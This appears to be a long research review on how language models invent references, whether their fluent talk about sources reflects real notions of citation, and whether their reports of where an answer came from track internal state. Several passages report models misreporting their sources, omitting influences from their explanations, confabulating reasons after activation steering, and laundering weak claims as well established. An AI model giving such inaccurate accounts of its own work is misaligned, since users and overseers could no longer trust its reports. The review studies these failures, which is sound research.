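Surface cues alone can be very informative. Naser trained a classifier on features such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the year, without using a model's activations or a database. It reached an AUC of 0.876, and averaged 0.834 on references from models left out of its training. One surface cue is "et al.", which appeared in 22% of the verified references and 5% of the others. These results are only loosely comparable with those from Chen and colleagues' probes, because Naser's classifier used the whole reference and could combine features in complex ways. A linear version reached an AUC of only 0.726.

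Chen and colleagues did not compare their probes with a classifier that had only the text of each field. Testing on new topics doesn't remove surface cues in that text. A famous paper can also come up under several topics, so some test references may have been nearly identical to ones in the training set. Surface cues might also explain why the probes did not transfer between fields, because a probe that has learned to link recent years with invented references can't apply that to a list of names.

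Similar scores in early and late layers, however, may not reflect the same information. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), truth probes were nearly perfect on simple statements from layer 4 onward, but the failure on negated statements that Levinstein and Herrmann had found appeared in layers 4 to 10 and not in the middle layers. The author signal at layer 46 is only slightly stronger than the early one, but it could likewise carry different information.

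### Intervening on individual neurons

To test whether such signals affect what the model writes, Chen and colleagues searched its feed-forward networks for individual neurons that predicted errors. They measured how much each neuron $n$ contributed to its network's output as

$$c_n = \frac{|a_n|\,\lVert w_n \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

where $a_n$ is the neuron's activation, $w_n$ is the vector through which it affects the output, and $y$ is the network's total output. From about 1.77 million neurons, they selected those whose contribution repeatedly predicted errors in a given field when they redrew the training sample. They then had the model generate about 100 references while they multiplied the activations of these neurons by four or set them to zero. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of random neurons.

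The table shows how often the model got each field right when the researchers intervened on the neurons for that field.

| Field | Neurons selected | No intervention | Multiplied by four | Switched off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 4.7% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 8.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 27.7% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 31.6% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
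| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 38.1% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Amplifying the neurons made every field worse, which Chen and colleagues consider the clearest evidence that these neurons contribute to errors. But the control only tested switching random neurons off, so multiplying random neurons by four might also have made the fields worse.

Switching off the selected neurons improved accuracy on titles and authors by about six points each, or roughly six references. It barely changed accuracy on DOIs and reduced it on years and venues. Compared with switching off random neurons, it gave better results on four of the five fields and tied on the fifth. This is largely because the random control did surprisingly badly, with accuracy on titles falling by 16 points after the loss of a tiny fraction of the model's neurons. The comparison gave a p-value of 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. With only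 four fields that differed, this was the lowest value the test could produce, however large the effect, since $(1/2)^4 = 0.0625$.

Changing the neurons for one field also affected other fields. Switching off the year neurons raised accuracy on authors to 23.2%, almost as much as switching off the author neurons did. Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced accuracy on authors to zero, perhaps because a model that has written a wrong title has no real authors to recall. Only the DOI neurons fit the theory, since amplifying them reduced accuracy on DOIs and no other field.

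### One signal of invention or several?

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained a single detector that works fairly well on many kinds of invention. This suggests that errors in different fields have something in common. They had open models write long answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history, including answers to about 1,000 prompts that asked for references. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then labelled the names, dates, citations and similar details as supported or unsupported.

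On new long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a single linear probe separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.87, while measures of the model's uncertainty reached only 0.71. The overall score covers all kinds of details together, so it doesn't show how well the probe does on references alone. The labels were also imperfect, since a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

The same probe detected wrong solutions to mathematical problems with an AUC of 0.86, although its training data included no mathematics. This suggests that it detects something more general than odd-looking names or dates. But the researchers scored each solution by the token that the probe rated highest, so long solutions had more chances to score highly, and they may also be wrong more often.

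Obeso and colleagues also trained versions of the probe that adjust the model slightly, and tested them on text that other models had written. The AUC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Much of the signal therefore cannot come from the act of inventing, because the model reading the text had not invented anything. The signal could reflect surface cues or whether the names and dates are familiar to that model. Larger models made better detectors, which favours the familiarity explanation, although their probes also had more adjustable parameters.

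Familiarity would also fit earlier findings that Obeso and colleagues describe. In those findings, directions in a model's activations marked whether the model recognised a person or thing and influenced whether it tried to answer or declined.

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), whose method Chen and colleagues adapted, also provides evidence for a shared signal. Gao's team used trivia questions to select fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons, then trained a classifier on those neurons to detect wrong answers. In Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier was right 82.7% of the time on trivia and 96.7% of the time on questions about things that do not exist, such as a medicine with a made-up name. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was right only 43.1% of the time on questions about nonexistent things, less often than a classifier using random neurons.

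Amplifying these neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's objections and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues therefore link them to a tendency to comply too readily. In their view, a model invents a reference because it complies with the request even when it has no suitable work to name.

Other results are evidence against a single signal. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) repeated the approach in six fields and five models. Classifiers scored an average AUC of 0.783 in the field they were trained on and 0.563 in the others. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues tested whether their classifier transferred, but did not measure whether different tasks select the same neurons.

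Both kinds of result can be true at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues that models have both general and specific directions. A probe trained on one kind of statement may pick up a mixture of them and fail on another kind, even though a general direction exists. Training on many kinds together can find the general direction. The two studies of references differ in roughly this way, since Chen and colleagues trained each probe on one field, while Obeso and colleagues trained theirs on many kinds of details. Conversely, a probe that works on everything could be adding together several specific signals.

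The transfer to mathematics suggests that at least part of the signal is shared. The evidence for separate signals is weaker, because surface cues could produce the same pattern. The pattern may also depend on the model. When Chen and colleagues repeated their transfer test on Mistral-Small-24B, probes for one field worked noticeably better on the others than in Qwen. A better test would be to train a probe on four fields, try it on the fifth, and compare it with a classifier given only the text.

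### A record or loosely joined parts?

A language model seems to link the details of a reference more loosely than a library catalogue, which keeps the title, authors, year and identifier together in one record. In one response collected by Topaz and colleagues, a model gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue and heart disease, but with the identifier of a paper on orthodontics.

Even when a model is given a paper's title, it often can't supply the rest of the reference. Thelwall (2026, *Do large language models know basic facts about journal articles?*) gave ChatGPT 4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021. The model rarely named the right journal and usually got the year wrong. The models that Topaz and colleagues studied did much better on both, but they could choose which paper to name, and the figures cover only references with a working identifier. When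 a model gave a real title without a working identifier, the journal was right only 67.7% of the time.

The parts are not independent of one another, though. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote 15 references at a time, it got the authors right in 13.1% of them, the title in 40.2%, the year in 40.6%, the venue in 38.6% and the DOI in 53.5%. If these were independent, all five would be right together in

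$$0.131 \times 0.402 \times 0.406 \times 0.386 \times 0.535 \approx 0.4\%$$

of references. Chen and colleagues found that 8.0% were correct overall, about 18 times as many. Some of this is unavoidable, because every field of an invented work tends to be wrong. But it also fits a model in which the links between the parts are strong for famous works, which training text mentions again and again, and weak for obscure ones. A well-known paper would then come out complete, as if from a record, while a lesser-known one would come out with the right title and the wrong coauthors.

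Activation patching could test whether a model stores a paper's details together or separately. A researcher could take a model that has just written the title of one famous paper, copy in the activation from the end of another famous title, and check the model's predictions for the authors, year and DOI separately, keeping the written text the same each time. If all three switched to the second paper, the model would have something close to a single record of that work. If only the authors switched, the title would be linked to each detail separately.

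## Does fluent talk about sources and citation show that a model has these notions?

A chatbot can explain what a citation is for, and why a page about Kampala's nightlife doesn't support a claim about Uganda's capital. It can also explain this to a child, or apply it to a case the user has just made up. People who explain citation this well usually know what a source is, so users may conclude that the chatbot does too.

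### The argument from fluent talk

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Language models explain sources, relevance and citation correctly and flexibly.
2. The best explanation is that they have structured notions of these things.
3. So they have these notions.

A structured notion of a source would be an internal structure that links statements to where they came from and guides the model both when it cites and when it talks about citing.

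The first premise is well supported. Reciting a definition from a style guide would not help a model with new cases. In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) showed GPT-4o 100 invented claims that all rested on a weak origin and asked it directly about the sourcing. It marked 97 correctly. The people and places were fictional, so it could not have memorised the answers.

The second premise is harder to defend. Good talk is evidence for a notion only if a model without the notion would be less likely to talk that well:

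$$\frac{P(\text{notion}\mid\text{talk})}{P(\text{no notion}\mid\text{talk})}=\frac{P(\text{talk}\mid\text{notion})}{P(\text{talk}\mid\text{no notion})}\times\frac{P(\text{notion})}{P(\text{no notion})}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of models with notions of sources and citation would talk fluently about them, and that 80% of models without these notions would too. Fluent talk would then multiply the odds that a model has the notions by only about 1.2, which should hardly change anyone's mind. The 80% figure is not unreasonable for a system trained on many library guides and style manuals. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) raises the more general worry that the features people use to judge an explanation's trustworthiness may systematically mislead them.

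### Defining a concept and using it

One way to test the second premise is to check whether models that define a concept correctly can also use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, none of which concerned sources.

They begin with why exams work for people. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks every possible example or definition as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation a person might have,

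$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake. But a model's mistakes need not follow human patterns, so it could answer all of those questions correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in it, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

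Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their initial test of understanding, and the models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, the models misjudged about 28% of examples, where guessing would give 50%, which the researchers report as a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 is chance. The models also failed 40% of the time both when producing an example under constraints and when editing one.

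In a separate test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then classified it in a new conversation. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, did so in about 1.5%. If one stable notion guided both steps, contradictions should be rare, so GPT-4o's results count against such a notion more than o3-mini's do.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that people also define concepts they can't apply, as when students memorise definitions to pass exams. It adds that other people can give examples of a concept without being able to define it. If so, defining a concept doesn't show that even a person understands it. Mancoridis and colleagues also had no human comparison group, so their study can't show how unusual the models' failures are. They give examples of mistakes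 that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not measure this. The post also mistakenly halves all the failure rates to undo the study's scaling. Only the classification rate was scaled in the main results, and the 40% figures are ordinary percentages.

Some of the failures may have had little to do with the concepts. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) applies the linguist's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a speaker manages on a given occasion. People who know grammar well still make mistakes when distracted. Similarly, a model may fail because the task makes extra demands, or because it receives text as tokens rather than letters. Tokens partly hide spelling and sound, so a model could understand what a haiku is and still miscount the syllables. This explanation is less plausible for the failures in game theory.

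The study therefore leaves the second premise with little support but doesn't refute it. Only 13 of the 224 definitions were wrong, too few to tell whether models that define a concept correctly are any better at using it. A correct definition might be weak evidence that a model can use the concept, or no evidence.

### Newer models

The seven models are now old, and nobody seems to have published results from the same benchmark on current ones. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) is the closest successor. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. Each model produced something meant to have a certain property and then judged whether it did. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then answered the rewritten question. Some models failed to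 choose "none of the above".

Mancoridis and Hitzig corrected the agreement rates for chance, much as Cohen's kappa does. Across the ten models, the corrected score was 0.89 when a model judged its own single example of a concept, but only 0.60 when it judged its own list of examples. Newer models therefore still apply concepts somewhat differently when writing than when judging.

These scores don't measure whether the models were right, and a model can apply a concept consistently but incorrectly. In a medical test, the models that gave more consistent answers also repeated more of the errors that physicians had identified.

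*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) includes more recent models. Despite its name, it concerns human rights, not second-hand evidence. A judge model scored 15 models from 1 to 5 on how well they understood a person's situation and how well they reasoned about what it allowed the person to do. All 15 scored lower on reasoning than on understanding, by 24% on average, but GPT-6.1-sol scored only 5% lower (4.17 compared with 4.41). The gap seems to shrink as models improve, although part of it could reflect stricter grading of reasoning.

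*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) proposes that models use separate internal pathways to state principles and to apply them, and calls this "computational split-brain syndrome". Separate pathways would explain why a model can define a notion it can't apply, but so would a single notion that is clear enough for a definition and too imprecise for hard cases. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

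### Rating sources as experts do

Reliability is more relevant to citation than haikus are. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepages of 2,286 news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites by fixed criteria. The models identified 85% to 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They did less well on reliable outlets, of which GPT-4o mini wrongly rejected 32% and Llama 4 Maverick 35%. All six models tended to reject reliable right-leaning outlets more often than other reliable ones.

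The models also gave keywords to explain their ratings. They associated reliable outlets with neutrality, transparency and factual reporting, and unreliable ones with words such as "misinformation" and "conspiracy". Loru and colleagues doubt that the models had evaluated anything, although these keywords look like a sensible account of reliability. Gemini's F1 score was 0.78 with only an outlet's web address and 0.86 with the homepage, so much of its rating must have come from what it had learned about the outlets in training.

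Gemini 2.0 Flash and 50 people without relevant expertise followed the same procedure, which allowed a direct comparison of their criteria. They chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the outlet's site and gave a verdict. Both put factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently ranked transparency about ownership among its top three, while people rarely chose it and often put it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

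Loru and colleagues warn of "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when surface plausibility replaces verification. A reader sees an answer that resembles an expert's judgement and assumes that it rests on the work an expert would have done.

The difference in criteria is weaker evidence than it first appears. It comes from one model and 27 Italian-language outlets. The people's verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's, and the model's use of ownership as a criterion is closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Where both sides ranked accuracy first, Loru and colleagues attribute the people's choice to understanding and Gemini's to word associations, but identical rankings can't be evidence of that difference. Rating a familiar outlet from its name isn't a fault either, since a well-informed person could do the same for *The New York Times*.

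Two judges can also both have some internal representation of reliability and reach the same verdicts by different criteria. One might look at who owns a newspaper and the other at its record of corrections. Liao and Cao's steering experiments suggest that at least one model has an internal signal for an outlet's credibility, so a difference in stated criteria can't show that models have no such signal.

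The criteria in a model's explanation may not be the ones it used. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), researchers raised a probability in a scenario, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase in 92% to 97% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. This isn't necessarily an error, since a factor can deserve a mention without being decisive. But it means that one can't infer a model's criteria from its explanations, whether to show that it judges like an expert or that it doesn't.

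### The claim that models do not evaluate at all

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, go further. They divide human judgement into seven stages, from perception to value, and argue that models have nothing equivalent at any of them. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, in which each step depends on learned probabilities. On their account, a model can distinguish likely continuations from unlikely ones but not true statements from false ones, and when it writes "I'm not sure", the words do not express any internal signal of confidence.

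They also redefine epistemia as a structural condition in which plausible language takes the place of evaluation, and which persists even if every answer is accurate. Quattrociocchi makes the same point in Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), writing that "where a human judges, a model correlates." On this view, fluent talk about sources doesn't show that a model has notions of sources and citation, because a good predictor of text would talk about them correctly anyway.

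The redefinition makes the claim hard to test by behaviour, because no level of accuracy could count against it. Only evidence about models' internals could, and some of it does count against the strongest version of the claim, that true and false continuations do not differ internally. For example, Obeso and colleagues' probe could often distinguish supported details from unsupported ones, though this doesn't show that the model evaluates claims.

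Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning to users but object to the comparison behind it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare a person who has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions with a model without its search tools, its users and the organisations that check its output. This partly builds a large difference into the premises. People also reason from correlations, express unjustified confidence and fail to suspend judgement. Science is reliable largely because records, replication and review catch such errors.

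Cabitza and Colombo think the whole practice of using a model is what matters. A telescope does not perceive, but astronomers can learn from it because they know how to check what it shows. A link can likewise help a reader verify a claim even if the model has no notion of a source. This is a good reply to the charge that language models have no place in producing knowledge. But it does not support the argument from fluent talk, because Cabitza and Colombo also deny that the model understands what it writes.

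### From labelling a source to acting on the label

*LaunderBench* tests notions of sourcing most directly. In its main example, several web pages give 1204 as the founding date of a fictional town, Veramoor. The pages cite one another, and the chain ends at an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini answered that the date was widely documented, while Claude Opus 4.8 traced it to a single guess. Jiao and colleagues call answers like GPT-4o-mini's citation laundering, because repetition has made a weak claim look well supported.

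They separate three abilities that such an answer requires: recognising what kind of source the model has, deciding how strongly that source allows it to assert the claim, and keeping to that decision in later steps.

One test of recognition used chains in which a witness told one person, who told another, and so on for up to six steps. The first person's report is testimony, because it comes from someone who established the fact directly. Every later report is hearsay. Four of the twelve models labelled every report correctly. GPT-4o made no errors when it read the chain as ordinary sentences in shuffled order, but when it got an explicit list of who told whom, its accuracy fell to 25% by the sixth step. This dependence on format suggests that GPT-4o lacks a firm grasp of hearsay.

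In ordinary answers, GPT-4o-mini called a claim established in 96 of 100 cases when given five pages that all went back to one weak origin, and GPT-4o did so in 72. Among the six models that did this most, 79% of such answers appealed to agreement between several sources, so these models talked fluently about sources but misjudged them. When one page carried an explicit warning that the figure was unverified, no model called the claim established in more than 4% of cases.

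Low rates in the main test could mean that a model had traced the citations, or just that it had noticed the forum post's tentative wording. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote every page in the same neutral style and changed only two citations, so that the pages depended on either one origin or two. The table gives results out of 100 for seven of the twelve models.

| Model | Weak claim called established in the main test | Established with one neutral origin | Established with two neutral origins | Single origin correctly identified when asked |
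|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 100 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 53 | 62 | 69 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 | 100 |

GPT-4.1 identified the single origin in 91 cases and called the claim established in 89, so it did both in at least 80. Identifying the origin rarely changed its answer. Sonnet's perfect score in the main test was mostly due to the wording of the weak page, since Sonnet responded to one neutral origin almost the same way as to two.

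GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers when only the citations changed. This is better evidence of a usable notion of independent sources than any explanation from the models, because they couldn't succeed just by using the right words. Still, the right answer depends partly on a convention. Jiao and colleagues chose a cautious rule for what counts as established, so a model that accepts a neutral page without a second source may just have a lower standard.

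To test the third ability, the researchers had models answer from their own written summaries, without the pages. GPT-4o, which had recognised 97 of the 100 weak cases when asked, now called 76 of the claims established. When the summary included its own label, the number fell to 3. Jiao and colleagues conclude that the judgement is lost when the model works from a summary. But GPT-4o had called 72 claims established when it could see the pages, so the summary can't be the main problem. Its ability to judge the sourcing seems to have little effect unless it is asked to state that judgement.

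Following a label takes less understanding than producing one. When a deliberately weak model supplied the labels, four cheaper models described the claim as established in 159 of 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. They almost always followed the label, whether it was right or wrong. A model could do this while understanding only as much about hearsay as it needs to follow an instruction.

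### What talk can show

Neither fluent talk about sources nor failure to apply the notion of a source shows whether a model has that notion. GPT-4o's 97 correct judgements are still successes despite its 72 laundered answers. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that models may switch between structured representations and shallow shortcuts, depending on which predicts text more efficiently. A model could then have a fairly good notion of a source that it uses when a user asks about sourcing, but rely on something cruder when it answers an ordinary question.

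Fluent talk about sources and citation does show that the model has learned how people use these words. It has learned that hearsay is weaker than testimony, that a source can support one claim and not another, and that a citation is wrong if the cited page never mentions the point. The model can draw such inferences about invented towns and people, so it has learned more than a stock of memorised sentences. One could reasonably call this a notion of citation in a thin sense.

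Studies of citation give some reason to doubt that the same structure guides the model's own citing. If asked when a document deserves a citation, a model would presumably respond that the document must support the claim. But experiments by Khan and Bhuyan and by van Dort and Heuss suggest that matching words can strongly influence what a model cites. A model could explain correctly how to cite and still choose its own citations largely by matching names. Neither study asked the models to explain citation, so this contrast between explanation and behavior is an inference.

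## What is a model reporting when it says where its answer came from?

A user who doubts an answer can ask the model where it came from. Researchers can test whether the reply is more than fluent talk about sources. Because the reply concerns one particular answer, they can alter the traces that answer left inside the model and see whether the reply changes. Afendulev and colleagues did this for the simplest version of the question, which is whether the answer came from a document in the prompt or from the model's own knowledge.

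### Three possible mechanisms

They started from 155 simple facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and the authors of books, and tested four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each model read a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to name the source of its answer as either "context" or "knowledge". The instructions told it to follow a relevant document even if the document contradicted its knowledge, and otherwise to answer from knowledge. For the capital of France, the expected results were:

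| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

A model could report its source by re-reading the document when asked and checking whether it contains the answer. It could instead compare the answer with what it learned in training, since "Tokyo" is unlikely to have come from memory. Or it could read a trace, which is information about the source that remains in the KV cache from when it answered.

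Comparing the answer with stored knowledge can't explain the whole table, because the answer "Paris" gets different reports in different rows. Re-reading the document would explain all four rows.

### Changing the document after the answer

If the model re-reads the document, changing the document after the answer should change the report. The researchers let each model answer, then edited the document's entries in the cache but not those of the question and answer. When a model had read that the capital was Tokyo and had answered "Tokyo", they deleted the document or replaced it with the sentence about Canada. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory, they inserted the sentence saying the capital is Paris.

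Replacing the documents did not change the reports in any of the four models. The models could read the new text, since they could quote it when asked.

A model could still produce these results by comparing the answer with what it learned in training. It would report "context" for "Tokyo" with or without the document, and it would keep reporting "knowledge" for "Paris". The next experiment therefore used pairs of runs with the same answer but different reports.

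### Copying and steering the trace

In one such pair, the model answers "Paris" both times, but reports "context" as the source after reading the sentence about Paris and "knowledge" after reading the sentence about snow. The researchers copied the cached keys and values of the question and answer from one run into the other, leaving the second run's document in place. Every report they tested changed to match the copied state, in both directions and in all four models. For example, a model given only the sentence about snow reported that "Paris" came from the context. Copying from a run with the same kind of document did not change the report.

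Copying the state did not change the wording of the document, the question or the answer, so rereading the text or comparing it with what the model knows can't explain why the model's report changed. The report depends on state that the model computed before anyone asked about the source. The result was almost as strong with Wikipedia paragraphs, where 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied state.

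The researchers steered the value vectors of the question and answer in the two smaller models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, to find out which part of the state matters. At each layer, they added or subtracted a multiple $\alpha$ of the average difference between runs with supporting and irrelevant documents. They computed these directions from some types of fact and tested them on others. With $\alpha = 3$, steering reversed 98.9% to 100% of reports for all four kinds of document, while random directions of the same length reversed at most 1.1%.

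A push of that size is three times the average natural difference. With $\alpha = 1$, steering reversed between none and 43% of reports, depending on the model and the document. The researchers therefore also exchanged values that had occurred naturally. They copied the full state from a donor run, but kept the part along the fitted direction $u$ as it had been in the recipient. For a value vector, this gives

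$$v' = v_D - (v_D \cdot u)\,u + (v_R \cdot u)\,u$$

where $v_D$ comes from the donor and $v_R$ from the recipient. They made a similar edit to the keys. Copying the full state had changed every report, but with this one component held fixed, only 1.1% changed in OLMo and none in Qwen. Copying only that component changed 97.9% and 100%. Holding fixed other directions that captured a similar amount of the difference between runs still left 100% and 94.7% of reports changed. A small part of the state therefore carries nearly the whole effect.

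The value directions also influence which source the model uses. The researchers applied them with $\alpha = 2$ while the model processed the question and generated its answer, and always steered against the instruction they gave. When they told the models to follow the document but steered towards memory, 71% of OLMo's answers and 51% of Qwen's switched to the remembered fact. When they told the models to prefer their own knowledge but steered towards the document, 85% and 73% switched. Random directions switched at most 4.1% of answers, except when OLMo was told to prefer its own knowledge, where they switched 24%. The value directions changed answers less than they changed reports, though the steering was also weaker and had to overcome an instruction.

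The same directions affect both the choice of source and the report about it, which partly meets Yetman's requirement that a representation serve more than one task. The study did not test whether these directions also affect citations.

### What the trace records

The trace may not record where the answer came from, because the contrast Afendulev and colleagues used for steering cannot distinguish a model using a document from a model merely having one that contains the answer.

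In a follow-up experiment, copying only the question's state changed 75% to 100% of reports in three of the four models, while copying only the answer's state changed at most 3%. Because the question's state is complete before the model writes the first word of its answer, most of what these models' reports depend on can't be a record of how the model wrote the answer. The reports could instead depend on a decision to use the document, or just on a sign that the document is relevant. The steering results were more mixed, with the answer's state mattering more in some conditions.

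They also built directions from runs with the same document but different instructions, one favouring the document and the other memory. These directions removed 31% to 100% of "context" reports, but almost never created one in Qwen. The answers in those runs also differed ("Tokyo" versus "Paris"), so this contrast doesn't isolate use of the document either.

A better test would use questions that the model answers with "Paris" whether the document says Paris or Tokyo. When the document says Paris, it supports the answer, but the answer does not depend on it. A report of "context" would then suggest that the trace tracks which information was available, while a report of "knowledge" would suggest that it tracks which information the model used.

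A report based on the trace can be wrong, whatever the trace records. In one test, the models had read that the capital was Tokyo and repeated it. The researchers then replaced only the models' internal state for the question with the one from a run with the sentence about snow. OLMo-3-7B reported "knowledge" as the source of 90% of these false answers, Qwen3-8B of all of them, and Qwen3-32B of only 26%. OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B could usually still read the false answer in the document. This is close to Harding's test for misrepresentation, except that the researchers created the error rather than finding it in an ordinary run.

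The study can't show how often ordinary source reports are right, because it included only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected. Most runs met this condition, but almost a fifth of OLMo-3-7B's runs with an irrelevant fact did not. The models were also asked about the source in only one wording, immediately after a short answer, and could choose between only two replies.

Source memory may be less reliable in longer tasks. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could distinguish items they had read from items they had generated. In an experiment with a heavier memory load, the models correctly attributed 66% of the items they had read and 48% of those they had generated.

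### How accurate source reports are

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured how accurately eleven commercial models report their sources. They asked factual questions along with a user's hesitant suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none".

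They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had first given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four repeats. They counted it as non-influential if the model had first given some other answer, or if it gave the suggested one in at least three of the repeats. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two groups, so a model that always credits the user, or never does, scores 0.50.

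| Model | Credited an influential suggestion | Credited a non-influential suggestion | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in at most 31% of cases. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, credited suggestions more often, but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference.

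Whether a model credits a source that influenced its answer depends heavily on the type of source. Qwen3-8B, which Afendulev and colleagues also tested, never credited a user's suggestion that had influenced its answer in a smaller test of 105 questions. It credited web search results 94% of the time when they had influenced its answer, but also 49% of the time when they had not. With longer passages that argued for a wrong answer, it tended to credit the passage even when the passage had not affected its answer. Its reports about documents and search results therefore seem to depend partly on what was available. A single trace that accurately recorded influence should not produce such different results for users and searches.

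The two studies would score the France example differently. If the document says Paris, Afendulev and colleagues expect the model to report "context". But the model would have answered "Paris" anyway, so by Zhou and colleagues' test, the document had no influence and the right report is "none". Like other removal tests, this one misses documents that the model used but did not need. Zhou and colleagues accept this limit and define influence only as a change in the answer.

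Training can make the reports more accurate. Zhou and colleagues took models' own responses, rewrote only the final line to match the measured influence, and fine-tuned four open models on these edited responses. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 on the smaller test and from 0.53 to 0.79 on the larger set used for the commercial models. Training on shuffled labels left it at 0.50, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement.

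Part of this gain is easy to achieve, because a model that gives a wrong answer the user suggested was usually influenced by the suggestion. But even among answers that agreed with the suggestion, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77 on the smaller test. The model may have learned to detect a trace of the suggestion's influence, or to estimate from the question alone whether it would have known the answer. Zhou and colleagues present the result as evidence of accurate reports, not of introspection. The skill also didn't transfer automatically, since training only on users' suggestions lowered the score for search results from 0.72 to 0.53.

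A model that can predict what will influence its decision may still fail to mention that influence when it explains the decision. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the model's decision changed. For example, adding "secretly" to a story about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report, might change the model's view of Jordan's motive from helpfulness to wanting credit. After ordinary fine-tuning, two models with 8 billion parameters could predict fairly well which insertions would change their decisions, but they struggled to mention those words in their explanations. Rewarding them for mentioning a word only when it had changed the decision raised the correlation between influence and mention from near zero to as much as 0.66. This skill transferred to new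 tasks but only weakly to other kinds of influence.

### Is a source report introspection?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for introspection. First, the report must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the internal state it describes. Third, that dependence must not run through the model's visible output. Fourth, the report must come from an internal representation of the state, and not just turn the state directly into words. If the state is the source trace, the copying experiment meets the second and third conditions, because the report changed while the text stayed the same. The experiment did not measure accuracy or test the fourth condition.

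In the closest precedent, Lindsey made Claude Opus 4.1 begin a reply with an out-of-place word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the activation pattern for "bread" to the tokens before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Adding it after the reply did not have a similar effect. As with the source trace, the model's report depended on earlier state, and altering that state produced a false report.

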